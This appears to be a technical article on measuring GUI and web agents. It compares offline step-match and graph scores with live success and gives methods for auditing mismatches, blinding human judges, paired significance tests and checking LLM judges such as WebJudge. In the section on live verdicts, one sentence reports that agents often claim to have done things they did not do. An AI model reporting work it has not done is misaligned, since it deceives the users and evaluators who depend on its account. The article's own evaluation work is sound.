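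The graph would solve the problem with the truck form if one annotator had entered the city first and another the date. After typing the date, the agent would see the page with the date filled in and the city blank, and would have to enter the city itself. Both routes would then lead to the same completed form. An agent can also combine the first half of one demonstration with the second half of another, even if no annotator took that route.

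A graph merged from demonstrations covers only the pages they visited. A form with four boxes has 16 possible pages, depending on which boxes are filled, and a single demonstration shows five of them. Two demonstrations in opposite orders show eight. Showing all 16 takes at least six demonstrations, because six of the pages have exactly two boxes filled and each demonstration passes through only one of those. Im and colleagues rejected graphs for MobiBench because of the annotation work they require. Merging can also wrongly combine two screens that look alike but differ in something that matters later, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

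Zhan and colleagues tested nine agents:

| Agent | Live success, 130 tasks | Offline success on graphs, 119 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 76.2% | 16.0% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5 | 68.5% | 20.2% |
| Doubao-1.5-UI-TARS | 53.1% | 10.1% |
| AutoGLM | 51.5% | 20.2% |
| UI-Venus-1.5 | 50.8% | 31.1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 43.8% | 14.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-Flash | 40.0% | 4.2% |
| GLM-4.6V | 33.8% | 11.8% |

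The rank correlation between the graph scores and the live scores is 0.31, about the same as for single-path scoring in the 2024 SeeAct comparison. UI-Venus-1.5 ranks first on the graphs but sixth live, while Qwen3-VL-Plus ranks fifth on the graphs but first live.

This is weak evidence against merged graphs, because the two columns cover different tasks in different apps. Zhan and colleagues warn against treating them as a controlled comparison. They suggest that the offline scores are lower partly because every action must match a recorded connection, while a live agent can recover by another route. The payment and travel tasks may also be harder. Testing the method would require running the same tasks offline and live, as Im and colleagues did.

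The study does report a more informative agreement figure for its live tests. A vision-language model judged those runs, and the team checked its verdicts on all of AutoGLM's runs by hand. The model and the humans agreed on 121 of the 130 tasks (93.08%). Because this figure counts matching verdicts, errors in opposite directions can't cancel out.

### Recovery and the agent's own choices

These methods still fail a task at its first unaccepted action, except AgentNetBench, which marks the step wrong and continues from the recorded state. None of them shows the agent the result of its mistake. Im and colleagues list this as a limitation, along with the lack of app crashes, pop-ups and advertisements.

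MobiBench tests a skill related to recovering from mistakes by having the agent check a proposed action before committing to it. With GPT-4.1, this check corrected 80 wrong actions but made 127 correct ones wrong, and task success fell from 42.7% to 38.2%. Recovery on a live phone is a different skill because the agent has to work from the screen its mistake produced.

Agents also differ in how well they use extra steps. On OSWorld-Verified, raising the limit from 15 to 50 steps increased Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate by 12.7 points, OpenAI CUA's by 5.3 and OpenCUA-7B's by 3.8. Recovery from mistakes explains only part of these gains, because most of the tasks need more than 15 actions anyway. An agent's single AgentNetBench score can't reflect how much it would gain from a longer run. Wang and colleagues expect the offline and live scores to correlate when the step limit is low, because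 agents then have few spare steps to correct mistakes.

A correct action can still make the rest of the task harder. One OSWorld task is to reopen the last closed browser tab. Wang and colleagues found that the same agent sometimes used a keyboard shortcut, which takes one action, and sometimes went through the history menu, which takes many actions and gives it more chances to fail. If a multi-branch benchmark recorded the shortcut as the default and also accepted opening the menu, an agent that opened the menu would get credit. The next saved screen would show the tab already open, so the benchmark would never test whether the agent could find the right entry in the menu.

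A merged graph could test this if an annotator had recorded the menu route. Im and colleagues propose two similar extensions to MobiBench. One would keep an additional path when annotators' routes differ greatly in length, and the other would record some demonstrations that contain mistakes. Both would require annotators to navigate more pages than MobiBench's single default path does.

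## Checking an offline score before relying on it

Most published scores were computed by single-path scoring, and a reader who has only the score can't recompute it with a better method. How much checking a score needs depends on how it will be used.

| Use | What the score has to get right | Reasonable check |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out which elements an agent misses | Single steps on known pages | Break the score down by operation and look through some mismatches |
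| Catching a regression between versions of one agent | The order of closely related agents | Use the same data and scorer, and confirm large changes live |
| Ranking agents of different kinds | The order of agents with different habits | Audit each agent's mismatches and run a paired live test |
| Claiming that an agent is ready for use | Completed tasks, recovery and side effects | Run it live and have people judge the results |

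For the first two uses, the step score may be enough. Element accuracy on the selecting steps shows whether an agent struggles with menus. Operation F1 helps little, because an agent that always answers CLICK already scores above 80%. The scorer probably rejects a similar share of valid actions from two versions of one agent, and Yang and colleagues' related agents mostly ranked in the same order in live tests. But the versions also need the same abilities. Two of Gan and colleagues' agents had equal step scores, yet one completed about a quarter as many live tasks as the other, partly because it couldn't write answers.

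### Auditing the mismatches

An audit estimates how many of the actions marked wrong were valid. Suppose an agent has a step success rate of 52%. An auditor draws 100 of its mismatches at random, and the judges find 40 of them valid. The estimated step validity is then

0.52 + 0.48 × 0.40 = 0.71

The 95% interval for 40 out of 100 is about 30% to 50%. The interval for step validity is narrower, about 67% to 76%, because this uncertainty affects only the 48% of steps that didn't match. This treats the 52% match rate as exact, but adding the sampling error from 1,339 steps, the size of the Cross-Task split with screenshots, would widen the interval by only about 0.3 points at each end. Steps from the same task tend to fail together, so 100 mismatches from ten tasks would give the auditor less information than 100 from eighty tasks.

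This calculation needs a step success rate averaged over all steps. If the published score averages per-task rates, as in Mind2Web, the auditor should weight each sampled mismatch by one over the number of steps in its task.

The audit corrects for valid actions that the scorer rejected on recorded pages, but not for actions it wrongly accepted, such as a click on the "Save for later" heart inside a clickable truck card. The auditor should therefore sample some matches too. If 5% of the matches were wrong, step validity would fall to about 69%.

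The audit also does not test how the agent handles its own history, the pages its choices lead to, or its own mistakes. An agent with a step validity of 71% could therefore complete few live tasks or most of them.

To compare two agents, the auditor has to sample mismatches from both. Suppose a second agent has a step success rate of only 48%, but the judges find 55 of its 100 sampled mismatches valid. Its step validity is then 77%, about five points higher than the first agent's. The 95% interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 12 points, so the original ranking may be wrong, but the audit doesn't establish that the second agent is better. If the auditor sampled 200 mismatches from each agent and the judges found the same shares valid, the interval would just exclude zero.

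### Keeping the judges blind

Each judge should see the task, the saved page, the recorded history and one highlighted action, and decide whether that action would advance the task. The auditor should hide which agent chose the action and mix in some unmarked reference actions. If the judges reject many reference actions, either the labels are poor or the judges are too strict. Judges should also be able to answer that they can't tell from the saved page. If they can't tell for 10 of the 100 mismatches and judge 40 others valid, the estimate becomes a range from 71% to 76%, before accounting for sampling error.

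*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure that would suit such an audit, although its annotators judged whole live runs rather than single steps. The annotators first practised on ten runs with known answers. At least two people then judged each of 106 runs independently. They saw the verdict and reasoning of an automatic judge, the Universal Verifier, only after giving their own verdicts, which they could then revise.

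The human judges changed 16.6% of their verdicts on task success, nearly all from success to failure. They may have noticed errors they had missed, or they may have deferred to the machine. In a mismatch audit, the reference action could similarly influence a judge who sees it first, because the judge may take it for the only right answer. It is safer to show the reference action after the judge's first verdict and keep the verdicts from before and after.

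Two judges will agree on some cases by chance. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each call 40 of 100 actions valid, they would be expected to agree on 52 by chance. If they agree on 80, κ is (0.80 − 0.52)/0.48 = 0.58. The audit should also report the plain agreement, because κ depends on how common each answer is. When Rosset and colleagues' annotators saw the automatic verdicts, their disagreements fell from 22 runs to 18, but κ fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because they marked more runs as failures, which raised the agreement expected by chance.

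### Running both agents on the same live tasks

Ranking different kinds of agents requires a live test in which all the agents attempt the same tasks. They should start from the same page with the same instructions and step limit, and run at about the same time so that they get the same version of each website.

Published live results often differ on these points. Xue and colleagues allowed SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E 25 steps but allowed Claude Computer Use 3.7 up to 50. Operator ran in OpenAI's own remote browser and took 2.6 times as many steps as a human annotator on the tasks it completed. At that rate, a task that takes a human 11 steps would take Operator about 29, so a 25-step limit would have stopped it.

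The program around the model matters too. On Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard, GPT-5 completed 42.3% of the tasks inside SeeAct and 32.0% inside Browser Use, with one run of each. A test comparing two models should therefore run both in the same program.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) describes McNemar's test as the standard choice for paired data like these. The coin-toss comparison of the 2024 SeeAct agents was the exact form of this test. If two agents attempt 230 tasks, and 46 are completed only by the first and 23 only by the second, the first agent leads by ten percentage points. Equally good agents would produce a split at least this uneven about 0.8% of the time.

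The number of tasks should be settled before the test. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a formula that, for pass-or-fail results, comes to

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

Here g is the true gap between the agents' success rates and d is the share of tasks that only one of them completes. The constants give an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the 5% significance level. Rounded, the formula gives these numbers of tasks:

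| Share completed by only one agent | 5-point gap | 10-point gap | 20-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 620 | 150 | 30 |
| 30% | 930 | 230 | 50 |
| 40% | 1,250 | 310 | 70 |

The exact coin-toss version of the test needs roughly 20 more tasks when two agents are ten points apart. If they disagree on 30% of tasks, a sensible plan is therefore about 250 tasks.

The share of tasks on which two agents disagree is a guess until someone runs a pilot. In EgoUseBench, the outcome changed on 27% of tasks when a single model ran under two conditions, and two different agents would probably disagree at least as often. If one agent completed 40% of tasks and the other 50%, and their successes were independent, they would disagree on half the tasks and the test would need about 385 tasks.

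If the budget fixes the number of tasks (N) instead, the smallest gap that the test would detect 80% of the time is about 2.8 × √(d/N), where d is the share of tasks on which the agents disagree. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) gives an example from another field, where two methods differed on 35 of 200 questions, so the smallest detectable gap was 8.3 points. With 50 live tasks and agents that disagree on 30% of them, the smallest detectable gap is 22 points.

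The same formula is useful for offline regressions. If two versions of an agent differ on 10% of the 1,339 Cross-Task steps, the smallest reliably detectable change is about 2.4 points, even if we treat the steps as independent.

Three mistakes can make a live test look larger than it is:

- **Using a calculator for unpaired samples.** For success rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30, Kotawala calculates that a paired test needs 1,028 tasks. Multiplying the per-group output of G*Power or R's pwr package by 1 − 0.30 gives 515, about half the right number.
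- **Ignoring shared websites.** Online-Mind2Web has about two tasks per website, and a website that blocks an agent can fail it on both. When Kotawala allowed for questions grouped by subject in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, the number of neighbouring ranks that the data couldn't reliably separate rose from four of nine to six.
- **Counting repeated runs as new tasks.** Three runs of 100 tasks are not 300 tasks. Repeats do reduce the noise, and the sample-size formula in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) includes them. The analyst should average each agent's runs within a task and then compare the averages with a paired t-test, or with a bootstrap that resamples whole tasks.

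The cleanest check is to score an agent offline and live on the same tasks, but few suitable tasks remain. In Online-Mind2Web, Xue and colleagues kept 167 tasks from the original Mind2Web, rewrote another 24, took 34 from Mind2Web-Live and wrote 75 new ones. With 167 tasks, a ten-point difference between two agents could be distinguished from chance only if they succeed and fail on mostly the same tasks. Some of the 167 may also come from Mind2Web's training split, which anyone testing a fine-tuned agent should check first.

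### Errors in the live verdicts

Live success is a better reference than a step score, but somebody still has to decide whether each run succeeded. WebJudge with o4-mini agrees with human judges on 85.7% of runs, and its success rates differ from theirs by an average of 3.8 points. The second figure is smaller because many errors cancel out. For three of the agents, the percentages that Xue and colleagues published imply these counts out of 300 runs:

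| Agent | Successes, people | Successes, WebJudge | Failures that WebJudge passed | Successes that WebJudge failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 92 | 90 | 21 | 23 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 169 | 142 | 13 | 40 |
| Operator | 184 | 175 | 20 | 29 |

The judge's estimate of SeeAct's success rate is almost exactly right, even though 44 of its verdicts on that agent are wrong. Its estimate for Claude is nine points too low. The judge marked about a quarter of each agent's real successes as failures, but Claude had more real successes, so more of them were miscounted.

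If WebJudge misjudges two agents at the same rates, the measured gap between their success rates will be smaller than the true one. WebJudge misjudges about 10% of SeeAct's real failures and 25% of its real successes, and those rates would reduce a true gap of 10 points to about 6.5. Detecting the smaller gap would take about 550 tasks instead of 230, even if its verdicts on the two agents still differed on only 30% of tasks, and Online-Mind2Web has only 300 tasks.

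The judge's error rates can also differ between agents. WebJudge marked only 16% of Operator's real successes as failures, so Operator's lead over Claude grew from 5 points by human judgement to 11 by WebJudge's. Correcting Operator's score with SeeAct's error rates would raise it to about 74%, compared with 61% by human judgement. A team that wants to correct for the judge's errors therefore needs human labels for each agent.

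People don't have to label every run. They can start with the tasks on which the verdicts differ, because McNemar's test uses only those. In the example with 230 tasks, that means checking 138 of the 460 runs. They should also check a random sample of the remaining runs, because the two verdicts on a task can match even when the real outcomes differ.

*StructAgent* (2026) is a good example of how to report a judge's accuracy. Its WebJudge-style judge, built on Qwen3.5-27B, agreed with human labels on 129 of 150 runs, wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14. The published error percentages, 4.7% for wrong passes and 9.3% for wrong fails, can't be used directly to correct a score because they are shares of all 150 runs, rather than of the runs that actually failed and succeeded, respectively.

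A judge that works well for one set of agents may fail on another. Rosset and colleagues tested WebJudge on 106 Online-Mind2Web runs by Fara-7B, a small Microsoft agent. WebJudge agreed with people on only 64% of the runs, with a κ of 0.26, and passed 40% of the runs that people had judged as failures. These rates imply that people passed about one run in six and WebJudge passed nearly half. Rosset's team was promoting its own verifier and had given annotators that verifier's criteria, which may have biased the results in its favour. Still, the result is a strong reason to check a sample of any new agent's runs by hand.

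One possible cause is that WebJudge doesn't read the agent's final answer. OSU NLP Group tells submitters to leave it out because agents often claim to have done things they didn't do, and the judge tends to accept those claims. But without the answer, WebJudge can't fail an agent for reporting the wrong price after finding the right truck. One of Rosset's annotators noticed that runs often went wrong at this last stage.

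WebJudge also keeps some of the strictness of step matching. Its instructions for Online-Mind2Web require the agent to apply certain conditions with the website's filters, and typing all of them into the search box counts as a failure. An agent could therefore find suitable results on the live site and still fail because of how it searched.

Newer judges may do better. *WebRetriever* (2026) reports that NavEval's verdicts agreed with people's 97.0% of the time. NavEval also reads the requests that the browser sends to the website. The figure covers runs by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, which each completed about 30% of the tasks, so it doesn't show how well NavEval judges stronger agents.

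Human judges aren't a perfect reference either. An expert on Rosset's team re-examined 30 runs that another benchmark's annotators had marked as successes and judged 8 of them failures. Some of these disagreements come from the definition of success. An agent that reaches a login wall may have done everything right without completing the task. GPT-5 executed well on 64.9% of its Online-Mind2Web runs but achieved the user's goal on only 48.6%, according to the Universal Verifier.

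### Changing websites and submission rules

The live tasks change over time. The *Online Mind2Web* dataset page lists 36 replacements on November 3, 2025 and ten more by January 2, 2026, which together make up 15% of the set. The maintainers try to keep each replacement on the same website and at a similar length, and they add a date to the ID of an updated task. If one agent was tested before these changes and another after, they should be compared only on the task IDs they share. OSU NLP Group publishes human verdicts for each task, so a new agent can be compared with an older one task by task without rerunning the older one, though the websites may have changed in the meantime.

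The current Online Mind2Web rules require each run to start from the specified website rather than a search engine, and to be judged automatically by WebJudge with o4-mini. Leaderboard submissions also need human evaluation. Kohli (2026) announced in *Careerflow is now the official human evaluation partner for Online Mind2Web* that Careerflow would do this, with more than one evaluator for each run. According to Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents*, the submitting team pays $3,500 for all 300 runs.

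Independent review can change a score noticeably. Yutori (2026) measured 94.5% for its agent Navigator n1.5, and the independent review later raised this to 97.3%. The best agent on Careerflow's list, Hark's Handoff, has 97.67%, a lead of one task in 300. Online-Mind2Web can therefore no longer separate the strongest agents, whoever judges the runs. The benchmark is still useful for agents with lower success rates, including most of those with published step scores.

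### What to report beside a step-match score

- The dataset version, the split, the number of steps and any excluded steps.
- The matching rules for elements and values, and whether the average is by task or by step.
- What the agent saw at each step, and whether it trained on demonstrations from the same source.
- Step success for each operation, with the always-CLICK score beside any operation F1.
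- For each agent, the number of mismatches audited, how many were valid or unclear, and how often the judges agreed.
- For live runs, the task IDs, dates, step limit and number of repeats, with counts of the tasks that both agents, only one or neither completed.
- The live judge's name and version, with its wrong passes and wrong failures against human labels for each agent.
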